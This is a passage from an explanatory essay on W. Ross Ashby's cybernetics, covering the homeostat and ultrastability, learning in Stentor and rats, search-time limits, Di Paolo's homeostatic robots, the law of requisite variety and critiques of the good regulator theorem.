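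Ashby compared this to a rat that has learned to find food down the right fork of a maze and then has to find it down the left. Unit 1 represents the rat and unit 2 the maze. An experimenter changes the environment, and the organism then changes internally to compensate. Ashby got the same result with three units in a ring.

He also tried complications that nobody had thought of until after the machine was finished. In one test, he joined the magnets of units 1 and 2 with a light glass fibre so that they could move only together. This made a stable arrangement of three units unstable, and the switches moved until they reached new values that restored stability. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable again because the new values worked only while the two magnets were joined.

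These experiments show that the mechanism works in a real machine with few parts, including under conditions its builder did not foresee. They do not show whether it would work in a machine with very many parts, where search time becomes a serious problem. Haug quotes Wiener as calling ultrastability "one of the great philosophical contributions of the present day".

### What the builder still has to supply

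An automatic pilot shows the difference from ordinary stability. It keeps an aeroplane level by moving the ailerons, the hinged flaps on the wings, to oppose any roll. If an engineer connects it backwards, it will increase every roll until the plane crashes. A homeostat in its place would also increase the roll at first. But once the plane had tilted far enough, the homeostat's switches would start to move, and at the first suitable setting it would bring the plane level and keep it there, provided the plane had enough height to survive the search.

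Ashby concluded that an ultrastable pilot could safely be connected at random. He made a more general claim about how much a designer has to specify. To make an ordinary linear system of 1,000 variables stable, somebody has to adjust at least 1,000 parameters correctly. For an ultrastable system of any size, he listed only six requirements:

- The organism and its environment together form a state-determined system.
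- The system is active.
- The species has definite essential variables.
- The system contains step-mechanisms.
- Their critical states are all similar.
- Those critical states bear a suitable relation to the limits of the essential variables.

Ashby used this mechanism to explain how so few genes can organise so many neurons. Genes need only specify the rules, and the same rules can apply to every part. Natural selection could also have built up the mechanism gradually. A mutation that produced a single step-mechanism, which changed state before an essential variable reached its limit, might slightly improve an animal's chances of survival, and later mutations could add more step-mechanisms.

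Comparing six with 1,000 makes ultrastability look better than it is, because the two numbers count different things. Each of the 1,000 adjustments is a single value, whereas one of the six items, "the species has definite essential variables", may cover dozens of sense organs, each with its own threshold. Ashby was right that the designer no longer has to find the correct settings, but the search has to find them instead.

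The designer also decides what the system seeks. Ashby showed this with an ultrastable system that has critical states at 0 and 10 and receives a signal about an outside quantity a. A signal of 5a − 20 stays between 0 and 10 only while a is between 4 and 6, so the system will settle on behaviour that keeps a near 5. If someone changes the signal to 5a + 5, the same system will keep a between −1 and 1. Similarly, a mobile machine that seeks bright light will seek red places if a red filter covers its sensor, and green places if the filter is green. Changing either the critical states or the sensor changes the goal, even if the rest of the machine stays the same.

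### Stentor, the rat and the trainer

Ashby proposed that living organisms use ultrastability to make their learned behaviour adaptive. His first example, *Stentor*, is a trumpet-shaped, single-celled pond organism with no nervous system. It anchors itself by its narrow end and draws in food with tiny hairs called cilia. In 1906 the American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings described releasing a cloud of red carmine particles into the water near one. At first it carried on as normal. Then it bent to one side, and if the particles kept coming, it briefly reversed its cilia to drive them away. Next it contracted into its tube for about half a minute. When it came out and met the carmine again, it contracted at once instead of bending first. After 10 or 15 minutes of this, it broke its attachment and swam off to build a new tube elsewhere.

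In Ashby's reading, the carmine pushes *Stentor*'s essential variables away from their normal values. This makes internal step-mechanisms jump until some new behaviour brings relief. Jennings had written much the same, that an injured organism keeps changing its behaviour until one of the changes happens to help. Ashby thought Jennings had grasped the main point but had given no physical reason why the process should keep the good changes and reject the bad ones, and ultrastability provided one.

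Biologists later stopped believing Jennings. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021), in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, explain that an attempt to repeat his work in the 1960s failed, but it used a different species of *Stentor*, one that prefers to swim about and left as soon as the carmine arrived. Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A complex hierarchy of avoidance behaviours in a single-cell eukaryote*, went back to Jennings's species, *Stentor roeseli*. Carmine rarely provoked a reaction in their experiments, so they used pulses of tiny plastic beads in a solution of sodium azide.

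All of Jennings's reactions appeared, though few individuals went through the whole series. The order was far from random. In all 44 cases in which an organism detached itself, it had contracted first. In 40 of the 44 cases in which an organism contracted and also bent its body or altered its cilia, the contraction came later. This fits poorly with Ashby's statement that in trial and error each trial is "not specially related to the preceding, nor better than it, but only different". *Stentor* generally tries less drastic reactions before giving up its place. Its behaviour looks more like a sequence ordered by evolution than a series of random trials. Gershman and colleagues quote Jennings as saying that the change in *Stentor* was "regulatory, not merely haphazard".

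Dexter and colleagues found one step that looks random. After each contraction, a *Stentor* was about as likely to detach as to stay, no matter how many times it had already contracted, so the share still attached after n contractions was close to (1/2)ⁿ. But the organism was choosing between two reactions it already had, and a fixed tendency to detach half the time would produce the same figures without any change in its internal settings.

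Ashby's next example was a rat in an experiment by the American psychologist O. H. Mowrer. The rat was in a box whose floor gave it electric shocks, and pressing a pedal turned them off. At first the rat jumped, ran, squealed and bit the floor until it happened to press the pedal. After about ten trials, it usually went straight to the pedal when the shock began. According to Ashby, the shock excites the brain strongly enough to make step-mechanisms change state, and they keep changing until the rat has connections that make it press the pedal when shocked. The loop is then stable, because any rise in voltage leads to a movement that removes it.

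The account fits, but it does not obviously explain why the rat needed about ten trials when it had already succeeded in the first. Ashby could reply that a setting that worked from one corner of the box might fail from another, so the rat had to search again. A mechanism that slightly strengthened whatever the rat did just before the shock stopped would explain the record at least as well, without any sudden jumps.

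Ashby argued that training works in the same way, with the trainer as part of the environment. If a house-dog gets a smack every time it jumps into a chair, settings that make it jump lead to strong stimulation and so tend to change, while settings that keep it on the floor stay. The trainer has to stop punishing when the dog behaves well, because continued smacks would change the good settings too. Ashby demonstrated this on the homeostat by playing the trainer himself. Whenever magnet 2 moved in the same direction as magnet 1, he forced magnet 3 to an extreme position. After two punishments, magnet 2 moved in the opposite direction to magnet 1, and it did so again in both remaining tests.

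Ashby had less to say about reward. He noted that thirsty dogs whose gullets opened to the outside drank about as much water as they needed and then stopped, although none of it reached their stomachs. The nervous system evidently has special mechanisms for such cases, but he did not know how they worked. He assumed that training by reward was not very different from training by pain.

Ashby applied the same idea to surgery. An experimenter had detached two of the muscles that turn a monkey's eye and reattached them the wrong way round, and later found that the monkey's eyes still moved together. Ashby argued that the same process could compensate for a reversed muscle or a reversed lever, because both belong to the brain's environment. He had to assume that the brain registers something wrong when the eyes fail to move together.

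### Must adaptive organisms be ultrastable?

Ashby argued that ultrastability could explain these cases, and also that "the organism must be ultrastable". He supported this stronger claim with an imaginary experiment. A pharmacologist finds that a drug slows a frog's heart in every test on one day and speeds it up in every test the next morning. A determinate system always does the same thing from the same state, so some variable must have changed overnight. Because the results were regular on the first day and again the next morning, that variable must have stayed constant during each set of tests. It therefore behaved like a step-mechanism, which stays constant, jumps and stays constant again. Chance events at the atomic scale might explain the change, but they would not explain the regular results before and after it.

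This reasoning is sound, and Ashby backed it with a mathematical proof, but it applies only where behaviour is regular, changes suddenly and is then regular again. Much learning does not fit this description, because the habit grows a little stronger with every trial. The variable that jumped may also lie outside the organism, for example if the pharmacologist opened a new bottle of the drug.

Even when the jump is internal, the argument does not establish what caused it. A heating system with a clock might switch between many programmes on different days of the year, behaving regularly under each. It would meet Ashby's formal definition of an ultrastable system, which requires only that the system be state-determined and contain a large number of step-mechanisms. Yet it would change programme on the set days however comfortable the house was, and it would never keep a programme because that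 programme worked.

To rule out such cases, Ashby also assumed that the organism adapts and that it does so by trial and error. He defined trial and error as making trials only when something is wrong, with no trial better than the one before, and stopping at the first that brings relief. From these assumptions he correctly deduced that the critical states lie between the normal values and the limits. But his definition already includes the two claims that make ultrastability distinctive, that trouble in the essential variables drives the changes and that the changes are blind, so the proof is not evidence for either.

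A system can also change its behaviour in response to danger without choosing the new behaviour at random. A flight computer, for example, might detect a jammed aileron, calculate the correct new setting and switch straight to it. *Stentor* seems to lie somewhere between this computer and the homeostat, since irritation sets off its reactions but they come in a useful order. Observations of behaviour can therefore support the slow loop without supporting random search.

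Ashby admitted that there was almost no direct evidence of step-mechanisms in the nervous system. He knew of nobody who had looked for them systematically, and a part that hardly ever changes is easy to overlook. His best candidates were the growing tips of nerve fibres. Biologists had watched these extend and retract in the tails of living tadpoles, and Ashby suggested that nerve cells might change their settings by making and breaking contact with one another.

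## Where trial and error fails, and what later designs changed

Ashby explained how ultrastability works before raising any major criticism of it, and then admitted that the homeostat was "by no means infallible". A machine that failed where animals fail would count in his favour, because he wanted to copy the brain, whereas a designer of calculating machines wants to outperform it.

### Failures that animals share

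An ultrastable system tries something new only when it meets a critical state, so it does nothing about a danger that never brings it to one. Animals spit out strychnine because it tastes very bitter, but they will swallow a tasteless poison. Ashby also cited a seven-year-old girl, described by two doctors in 1949, who seemed healthy but could not feel pain. When she was one, her parents noticed that her arm was crooked, and X-rays showed a recent fracture and dislocation, though she had never complained. Three months later she injured her right elbow in the same way. At the seaside she crawled over rocks until her hands and knees had lost their skin, and several times her mother smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against the hot stove. Her body had the same limits as any other child's, but she did not feel the pain that should have made her change her behaviour before she reached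 them.

Sudden dangers defeat the mechanism even when its critical states are in the right place. Ashby imagined a homeostat connected to a relay that would release a powerful spring if the machine passed through one particular state, dragging the magnets far from their central positions. The homeostat would do nothing to avoid that state, because nothing changes as the machine approaches it. Hunters and pest controllers exploit the same weakness in animals. A stalking cat keeps the scene peaceful for as long as it can, and a person poisoning rats makes sure that the first dose kills.

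The homeostat is only partly like an animal in this respect. Ashby mentioned a pike that "at first" kept hitting a glass plate while chasing minnows, which suggests that it later learned to avoid the plate. Many animals also learn to fear a sight or smell that comes before an injury, but the homeostat cannot connect an early sign with later harm.

The time between trials matters too. If a system abandons a setting too quickly, it may miss one that was about to work, but if it waits too long, a bad setting may seriously damage it. Ashby had to add a device to the homeostat that let its switches move only every two or three seconds. The right delay depends on how fast the surroundings respond. Ashby's six requirements for an ultrastable system do not mention the delay, so the designer has to get it right in addition to meeting them.

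### All or nothing

Ashby also found two ways in which the homeostat differs from animals. First, it shows no partial success. In one run its first three trials failed completely and the next succeeded completely, whereas a puppy gets steadier on its legs day by day. Second, it does not retain earlier adaptations. If it adapts to one environment and then to another, it has to start again when it returns to the first, whereas a child who learns "two times three" still remembers "two times two".

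Ashby showed one exception to this forgetting by occasionally reversing one of the homeostat's connections by hand, so that the machine faced two environments in turn. The machine lost any setting that suited only one of them at the next reversal, and kept the first setting that suited both. A snake has such a solution, since the same way of moving works in undergrowth and in water. A cat needs a similar solution to catch both mice, which run into corners, and birds, which fly upwards.

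### How long the search takes

The audience was sceptical when Ashby showed the homeostat at a conference in New York in March 1952. According to a passage by Di Paolo and Inman Harvey quoted on ashby.info, learning seemed to them too complex to come from random mechanisms alone. Ashby's arithmetic partly supports that doubt.

He supposed that any one setting has a 1 in 10 chance of being stable in a given environment, and that the chances for different environments are independent. The chance that a setting suits N environments is then 1 in 10ᴺ. If the search takes one second on average when N = 1, it takes

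t = 10ᴺ / 10 seconds

for N environments. Three environments need 100 seconds, ten need about 32 years, and twenty need some 3.2 billion centuries. A faster machine would hardly help, because working a million times faster would make room for only six more environments.

The system would run out of time before it ran out of settings to try. With n step-mechanisms that can each take two values, it has up to 2ⁿ fields. Ashby calculated that 35 step-mechanisms would supply ten new fields a second, day and night, for seventy years without a repeat. He remarked that "success at the millionth trial is equivalent to failure".

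The enormous figure for twenty environments depends on the assumption that they have nothing in common. If a setting that suits the first environment instead has a 90 per cent chance of suiting each further one, the chance of suiting all twenty is 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 1 in 74, and the search takes about seven seconds. Real environments presumably lie between these two cases.

Ashby had a second argument that does not depend on the number of environments. Even a single environment may require a very large number of variables to become stable together. Suppose that each of N variables has a chance p of becoming stable in any one second. If one unstable variable is enough to upset all the others, the system has to wait until all N succeed in the same second. If each variable stays stable once it has succeeded, the wait is far shorter. With 1,000 variables and p = ½, the average waits are as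 follows:

| How the variables become stable | Formula | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| All in the same second | 1/pᴺ | About 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
| One after another | N/p | About 33 minutes |
| Separately, all searching at once | Of the order of 1/p | About 2 seconds for a typical variable and 11 for the slowest |

Ashby mistakenly gave eight minutes for the middle case. The correct figure is 1,000 divided by ½, which is 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. The error doesn't affect his conclusion, because the wait in the first case is 1/p raised to the power of 1,000, while the wait in the middle case is only 1,000 times 1/p.

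Car number-plates show the same contrast. Seeing ten cars in a row with plates ending in 0 through 9, in order, would take about ten billion cars. Waiting for a 0, then for the next 1, and so on up to 9 would take only about 100. Crystals can form for the same reason. Billions of molecules will never fall into the right places at once, but each can join a crystal that has already started growing.

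### Parts that adapt separately

The simplest remedy is to divide the organism into independent parts. Some animals come close to this. The biologist Parker fed a sea anemone alternately with meat and with filter paper soaked in meat juice, always on the same side of its mouth. After eight or ten trials it took only the meat. When he switched to the other side, it accepted the paper again and had to learn afresh. Independent parts can succeed one by one, and none loses what it has learned when another learns. But they cannot deal with surroundings in which everything affects everything else.

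Ashby found a middle ground in variables that are active only some of the time, which he called part-functions. Examples are the pressure on a brake pedal and the activity of the mechanism for shivering. The variables on either side of a part-function can affect each other through it only while it is active, because a constant variable passes on no changes. A learner driver may find that changing gear makes the car swerve towards the pavement. For a skilled driver, steering and changing gear are independent on a straight road but work together at a sharp corner.

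In a system made of part-functions, different situations activate different sets of variables, which Ashby called dispersion. It happens in the sense organs, where a light touch excites one kind of receptor in the skin and a pinprick excites another. Ashby proved that a system of N variables with only k active on average is as hard to stabilise as a system of k variables that are always active.

Ashby called many ultrastable systems joined together a "multistable system", in which each system has step-mechanisms that directly affect only its own part. If eight variables each have an even chance of becoming stable in any second, a setting that stabilises all eight turns up about once in 256 seconds, but one that stabilises a particular four turns up about once in 16. If the surroundings allow the two groups of four to be dealt with separately, the system will almost always succeed in two stages,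 which take about 32 seconds in total even if one has to follow the other. No part of the system has to choose this route, because it tends to finish first anyway.

Ashby tried a small version on the homeostat. He put bars across units 2 and 3 so that unit 1 interacted with unit 2 when its magnet was on one side of the centre and with unit 3 when it was on the other. The switch in unit 1 moved to a position that worked with unit 2 but not unit 3, then to one that worked with unit 3 but not unit 2. The third position also failed, and the fourth worked with both. The test shows that parts that meet only occasionally can adapt to each other. But unit 1 still had to find one setting for two partners, and that kind of search becomes hopeless as the number of partners grows.

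### Keeping what has been learned

Ashby proved that an old adaptation survives while a new one forms if and only if a wall of constant variables separates the parts that the old one uses from the step-mechanisms that the new one changes. He then argued that the nervous system must be roughly multistable, because it keeps old habits while learning new ones but is not made of permanently separate parts. The argument shows that temporary walls must exist, but not that they will appear in the right places if the brain's connections are largely random, as he assumed.

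Ashby recognized that random dispersion may send two unrelated reactions through the same variables, and that every new search is likely to change some settings that older habits need. He pointed out that people do forget in this way. In an experiment by Müller and Pilzecker, people who rested for half an hour after a lesson recalled 56 per cent of it, while those who spent the half-hour learning something else recalled 26 per cent. Other experiments found that interference was worst when the new material resembled the old, as Ashby's theory predicts, but so would any theory in which similar memories share parts of the brain.

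One solution is for old habits to become fixed. Ashby cited an experiment in which rats seemed to lose all memory of a maze if they had an electrically induced convulsion within about half an hour of running it, but kept the memory if the convulsion came later. Suppose a young animal has learned to move about without bumping into things, and this habit is now fixed. When the animal starts looking for ways to get food, the old habit acts as part of its environment, and only ways of feeding that avoid collisions will last. Skills can build on one another like this, as when a puppy learns to run and then to catch rabbits. However, a fixed habit cannot be corrected if the surroundings change.

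Ashby admitted that he could not prove that his method would co-ordinate ten billion neurons. He relied on a comparison with natural selection, which also makes random changes and removes those that do harm, and which has co-ordinated reflexes and thousands of chemical reactions. He suggested that a person goes through a comparable number of trials. For example, putting the cap on a pen without damaging the nib draws on years of threading needles, buttoning shirts and putting keys into locks. The comparison leaves out the fact that natural selection acts on many organisms at once and still works when most of them die, while an individual has to survive all its own trials.

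A few years later, Ashby (1956) gave a more exact reason for doubt in *Volume 20 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*. He concluded that a system which corrects many reactions will settle at a certain fraction correct and drift back to it after doing better, because the more reactions are right, the more likely it is that correcting another will upset some of them. Suppose a system has 100 reactions to learn, and each correction fixes one but has a 2 per cent chance of upsetting each reaction that is already right. With 20 right, a correction gains one and loses 0.4 on average. With 50 right, it also loses one on average, so progress stops at half. If the chance of an upset were only 0.5 per cent, the average loss would always be smaller than the gain.

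Giving the reactions more room would reduce the upsets, but Ashby calculated that keeping r reactions apart by chance would take about r² places, or 10,000 places for 100 reactions. He decided that the system had to send each correction fairly accurately to the step-mechanisms responsible for the error. One method was to mark every recently active pathway and change only those. In 1957 he noted that others, including the American researcher Marvin Minsky, were already building machines that did this. This changed the theory considerably, because the system now needed information about where to make a change, although the new settings could still be random.

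Ashby meant to demonstrate multistability with a machine called DAMS, short for "dispersive and multistable system", but it never succeeded as the homeostat had. According to his index cards on ashby.info, he neglected it from March 1953 until August 1956, and he later wrote that it "was built by an ignoramus". ashby.info's *DAMS Mark II (Dispersive and Multistable System)* lists his cards on a second version. On these he decided that relays could do everything he needed and that he should design for survival because "all else will come". Another card is about inventing a game to show what the machine was good at, whereas Ashby could test the homeostat by reversing any wire he liked.

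### A robot with reversed vision

Ashby's idea of adaptation through internal stability returned in simulated robots about half a century later. By then, neuroscientists had found that real neurons strengthen or weaken their incoming connections to keep their firing rates within bounds. In 2000, Di Paolo used this finding in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* to build the light-seeking robot whose essential variables were its neurons' activity levels. When a neuron's activity went out of bounds, its connections began to change. This also avoids the problem of where to send corrections, because an out-of-bounds neuron changes only the connections near it.

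The robots' task was to approach a series of lights. Di Paolo produced the robots by artificial evolution, in which a program keeps the better performers from a population and varies them over many generations. Robots scored well if they reached the lights and kept their neurons within bounds. Di Paolo then swapped their left and right light sensors, copying an experiment in which a person gradually learned to cope with glasses that distorted the field of view.

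At first the robots could no longer find the lights. In most cases the activity of their neurons went out of bounds and their connections started to change. After long periods of poor performance, the robots adapted and approached the lights again. They also eventually recovered from large changes in the strength of their motors and sensors. During their evolution they had been tested only with normal vision, so they had not been directly selected for recovering from the swap.

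Santos, Husbands and Froese, in *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions*, published a smaller version in 2010 that shows the mechanism in more detail. Their robot has a round body, two motors, two light sensors and only three neurons, all connected to one another. One of the rules by which a connection can change is

Δw = δ η p zⱼ zᵢ,

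where Δw is the change in the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, and zⱼ and zᵢ are the two neurons' outputs. Evolution sets η, the speed and direction of change, and δ keeps the strength between −8 and 8. The factor p depends on the state of neuron i. It is zero while the neuron is within bounds, so the connection then stays as it is.

The robot ran for 15,000 simulated seconds, and its sensors swapped sides every 250 seconds, switching its vision between normal and reversed. With normal vision it found the lights throughout. After the first swap it mostly turned on the spot. Its performance with reversed vision then rose steadily from near zero over about the first 10,000 seconds, which included 20 periods of reversed vision. The homeostat could not show this kind of gradual improvement. By the end, the robot approached the lights with both normal and reversed vision.

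The robot also kept its old skill while learning the new one, although its three neurons had no walls of constant variables between them. The pattern of neural activity behind the old skill changed, but the behaviour stayed much the same. Normal vision came back every 250 seconds, so the old skill never went long unused, and any change that spoiled it would soon have caused trouble. The result therefore resembles Ashby's test with the alternating connection more than a child's memory of a sum after a year without practice. The experiment also used only two environments, so it gives little evidence of how the search time would grow with twenty.

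Iizuka and Di Paolo later used the same approach to study preference. They gave a simulated robot two separate zones in which its neurons were stable, instead of one. They wanted a preference to emerge from the robot's whole way of behaving, without a component that stored it. In *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) explain that what the robot does affects when its connections change, and those changes then restrict what it does.

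### Did stability cause the recovery?

Out-of-bounds activity must have caused the connections to change, because the rules allow no change without it. But this does not explain why the changes brought back the search for lights. A neuron can be within bounds whether or not the robot is near a light, and a robot that sat still in the dark might have stable neurons. Once it settled into that state, the rules would not change its connections to move it out.

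Evolution seems to have linked stable neurons to successful behaviour in Di Paolo's robots. The robots scored well only if they found lights and had stable neurons at the same time, which favoured networks in which the two went together. When reversed vision disrupted the behaviour, it usually destabilised the neurons too, and the changes that restored stability tended to restore the behaviour. But the neurons went out of bounds only "in most cases". Some robots, like the girl who felt no pain, had no internal signal that something was wrong. They lost their way while their neurons stayed within bounds, so nothing triggered a change in their connections.

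In the smaller robot, the designers built in the link deliberately. Santos and colleagues combined success at finding lights and neural stability into a single score, F. With normal vision, they selected for a high F throughout the robot's life. With reversed vision, they selected for a high 2(1 − F) in the first half and a high 2F in the second, so a robot did best if it was lost and unstable at first and recovered later. The researchers assumed that unfamiliar conditions naturally upset a nervous system and wrote that assumption into the score, so the robot's early instability is not evidence for it. The experiment does show that such a robot is possible, and that once it has adapted, it can switch between the two kinds of vision without its neurons going out of bounds again.

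Evolution also set the speed and direction in which each connection changed, so the robots did not search blindly as the homeostat did. Selection over many generations had already done part of what Ashby left to chance within a single lifetime. One way to measure how much stability contributes would be to evolve robots only to find lights, add the same bounds and rules of change afterwards, and then swap their sensors. If those robots recovered as often as Di Paolo's, neural stability would explain most of the recovery. If they settled into some stable but useless habit, the explanation would be the link that evolution had made between stability and finding lights.

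## What any regulator needs: enough responses and enough information

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby looked for limits that bind every regulator, whether it came from natural selection, an engineer or a blind search like the homeostat's. He found that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it meets, and enough information to choose the right response each time. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), Conant and Ashby argued that a good regulator must also model whatever it regulates. Their proof supports much less than that, and several later writers have tried to repair it.

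### Blocking variety

Ashby imagined choosing between two water baths by testing each for a day against similar disturbances and then comparing their temperature records. He can tell when something heated or cooled bath A because its recorded temperature rises and falls. Bath B is better because he cannot get this information from its record. Similarly, passengers on an aircraft with a good automatic pilot cannot tell whether it is gusty outside, and a family with a skilled provider may live through hard times without noticing.

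Ashby defined variety as the number of distinguishable states in a set, or the logarithm of that number. With base 2 logarithms the unit is the bit, so a set of eight states has a variety of 3 bits. Only some states of the essential variables are good, so the good states have less variety than the full set. A regulator therefore has to stop variety from passing from the disturbances to the essential variables. It also has to keep those variables in good states, because a bath that stayed at 80 °C would show as little variety as one that stayed at 37 °C.

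A tortoise's shell blocks variety passively, by reducing all sorts of blows and bites to a negligible disturbance of the tissues inside. A fencer without armour has to watch his opponent and parry each thrust, so a great deal of information enters through his eyes. If he succeeds, none of that information reaches his blood, and his blood volume stays normal, much as if there had been no duel.

Ashby used this contrast to explain why higher animals have sensitive skins and an urge to explore, even though avoiding variety might seem safer. They use the variety they take in through their senses to block the variety that would otherwise harm them.

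### The law of requisite variety

Ashby derived his limit on regulators from a game between two players, D for disturbance and R for regulator. D picks a row of a table. R sees the row and picks a column, and the entry where they cross is the outcome. R tries to keep the number of different outcomes as small as possible.

Some tables make regulation too easy. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler expects one of three guests but does not know which. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. Two drinks, gin and sherry, are enough to please whoever comes, because sherry suits both men. Ashby excluded such cases by requiring that no outcome appear twice in the same column, so if R always makes the same response, every change of disturbance changes the outcome.

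The following table has six disturbances and two responses, and meets Ashby's condition:

| Disturbance | Outcome if R plays α | Outcome if R plays β | R's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | d | α | a |
| 2 | d | a | β | a |
| 3 | b | e | α | b |
| 4 | e | b | β | b |
| 5 | c | f | α | c |
| 6 | f | c | β | c |

R reduces the outcomes to three, and no strategy can do better. Each outcome appears at most once in each of the two columns, so it can result from at most two disturbances. Six disturbances therefore lead to at least three outcomes. In general, with r disturbances and c responses, there are at least r/c different outcomes.

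If V_D, V_R and V_O are the logarithms of the numbers of disturbances, responses and outcomes, this becomes

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R.

In the example, 2.58 bits minus 1 bit leaves 1.58 bits, the base-2 logarithm of three. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety, and summed it up as "variety can destroy variety".

The law sets a minimum that R cannot always reach. If column β contained the outcomes g to l, R would end up with six different outcomes whatever it did. Reaching the minimum may also not be enough to survive, because the law limits only how many different outcomes there are, not whether they are good. If R can live only with outcome a, it survives disturbances 1 and 2 and dies from the other four. If it can live with a, b and c, it survives all six. Under Ashby's condition, the number of good outcomes multiplied by the number of responses must be at least the number of disturbances,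 so an organism with wide limits may manage with fewer responses than one with narrow limits.

Passive buffering relaxes the law. It does so when several disturbances lead to the same outcome even though the response stays the same. If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, it can cover k times as many disturbances, and the limit becomes

V_O ≥ V_D − log k − V_R.

With k = 2, the six disturbances could lead to as few as two outcomes, and with k = 3 to only one. With k = 6, a single fixed response could be enough, as with the tortoise. The value of k depends on how finely the observer distinguishes outcomes. A seal's blubber may let its body temperature vary slightly from day to day, and these temperatures count as one outcome only if the difference does not matter.

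Ashby stressed that the law "owes nothing to experiment". It is a fact about rectangular tables, so no new device can break it. He admitted that it is obvious in simple cases. For example, a photographer with twenty subjects that differ in distance and lighting needs a camera with at least twenty settings. Ashby thought the law would be more useful for very large systems. He suggested that Hitler's power to regulate Germany had amounted to "1 man-power, and no more", but said that this remained to be tested.

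The dictator is a poor example because the law limits how many different situations he can answer with different decisions of his own. It does not limit how large an effect each decision can have, such as an order that starts a war.

### Where the information comes from

A regulator with many responses will still fail if it cannot tell the disturbances apart. Ashby therefore restated the law to say that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel from the disturbance to the response. He compared this with a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, about how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message.

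In another of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day, or ten million in total. His intelligence comes through ten signallers, who each transmit 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter. Together they transmit 576,000 bits a day, far too few for complete regulation. Even with perfect intelligence, he could not regulate completely, because he can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day. Real generals do not need complete regulation, since most of the enemy's possible movements would make no difference to them.

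The source of the information matters as well as the amount. A centre in a cow's brain generates more heat when the cow's blood cools. Conant and Ashby called this error-controlled regulation, and it always lets some variation through because the blood has to cool before the centre responds. But if an experimenter puts a sensitive thermometer in the cow's brain and drives ice-cold air past the animal, the temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have detected the cold air. This second kind of regulation can in principle be perfect, since the body responds to the cause of an error before the error occurs.

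Conant and Ashby considered error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior", and thought the cow kept it only as a reserve. It is still a valuable reserve because it works against causes the animal cannot detect, and the homeostat relies on it entirely.

Later physicists put the limit in terms of probability. They used entropy, which measures how uncertain a quantity is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

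For n equally likely states the entropy is log₂ n bits, the same as their variety, and for unequal probabilities it is lower. The mutual information I(X;C) is the number of bits by which knowing C reduces the uncertainty about X. Touchette and Lloyd (1999), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, considered a controller C that observes a system X and then acts on it once. They proved that the entropy it can remove is limited by

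ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C),

where ΔH_open is the most that any controller could remove without observing the system. Each bit of information therefore buys at most one extra bit of control, as they put it in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*.

Suppose a dial has four equally likely positions, 0 to 3, and a controller can turn it by any number of steps. Turning it blindly leaves all four positions equally likely, so it removes no uncertainty. A controller that learns only whether the dial is at 2 or above can turn it back two steps when it is. The dial is then at 0 or 1, so one bit of information has removed one of the two bits of uncertainty. A controller that learns the exact position can always return the dial to 0. But if the dial has a reset button that works from any position, pressing it blindly removes both bits and observation adds nothing, just as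 a tortoise's shell can protect it without the tortoise identifying the threat.

By the same inequality, if a controller removes more entropy than any blind controller could, it must have had information about the system at least equal to the excess. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) presents this as one of the few results that allow an observer to infer modelling from success. The observer can infer only a correlation between controller and system, which is less than most people mean by a model.

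### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby wanted a stronger conclusion. In their setting, S is the state of the system, which varies with fixed probabilities, and R is the regulator's response. S and R together determine the outcome, Z = ψ(R, S). The response may involve chance, so the probabilities p(R|S) describe the regulator's behavior. A regulator is optimal if it makes H(Z), the entropy of the outcomes, as small as possible. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulators respond to each state of the system in one fixed way, given by a mapping h: S → R.

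The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes makes a response that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to z₂. If it always chose whichever outcome is more probable overall, the probabilities would become more unequal and the entropy would fall. The regulator was therefore not optimal after all, so every response it uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome.
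2. If it uses several responses that lead to the same outcome, it can drop all but one without changing the entropy. What remains is a single response to each state.

Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, works through an example with three equally likely states. A regulator produces outcome z₁ in the second and third states, but in the first it tosses a coin between a response that leads to z₁ and one that leads to z₃. The outcome is therefore z₁ with probability 5/6 and z₃ with probability 1/6, which gives an entropy of about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always chooses the response that leads to z₁ in the first state, the entropy drops to zero. In the second state two responses lead to z₁, so tossing a coin between them would not raise the entropy, but it would be needlessly complicated.

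Conant and Ashby concluded that anyone who designs a regulator must make a model, and that a brain, so far as it is successful and efficient in keeping its owner alive, must learn by forming models of its environment.

### Why the slogan goes too far

The theorem allows optimal regulators that are not models. Conant and Ashby admitted this but dismissed such regulators as "unnecessarily complex", which in their proof means only that the regulators choose at random between responses with the same result.

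A bigger difficulty is that very little is needed to count as a model. Harwood points out that the one fixed response may be the same for every state, in which case watching the regulator would reveal nothing about the system. A brick resting on the dial's reset button would be an optimal regulator of the simplest kind, and so a "model" of the dial. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, gives the opposite case, a regulator that just copies its input and so would count as a model of a very complex system without having to work anything out.

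Wentworth also found that the paper's diagram and proof don't match. In the diagram, the regulator receives information about the disturbance, but in the proof it chooses its response as if it knew the exact state of the system, which real animals never know.

Low entropy is also a poor measure of success for anything that has to stay alive, because a steady outcome can still be a fatal one. Harwood repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 °F. A corpse in a cold store also has a very steady temperature. Conant and Ashby began with a better criterion, that the outcome should always fall in a set of good events, but then chose entropy because it also applies to outcomes that one can classify but not measure.

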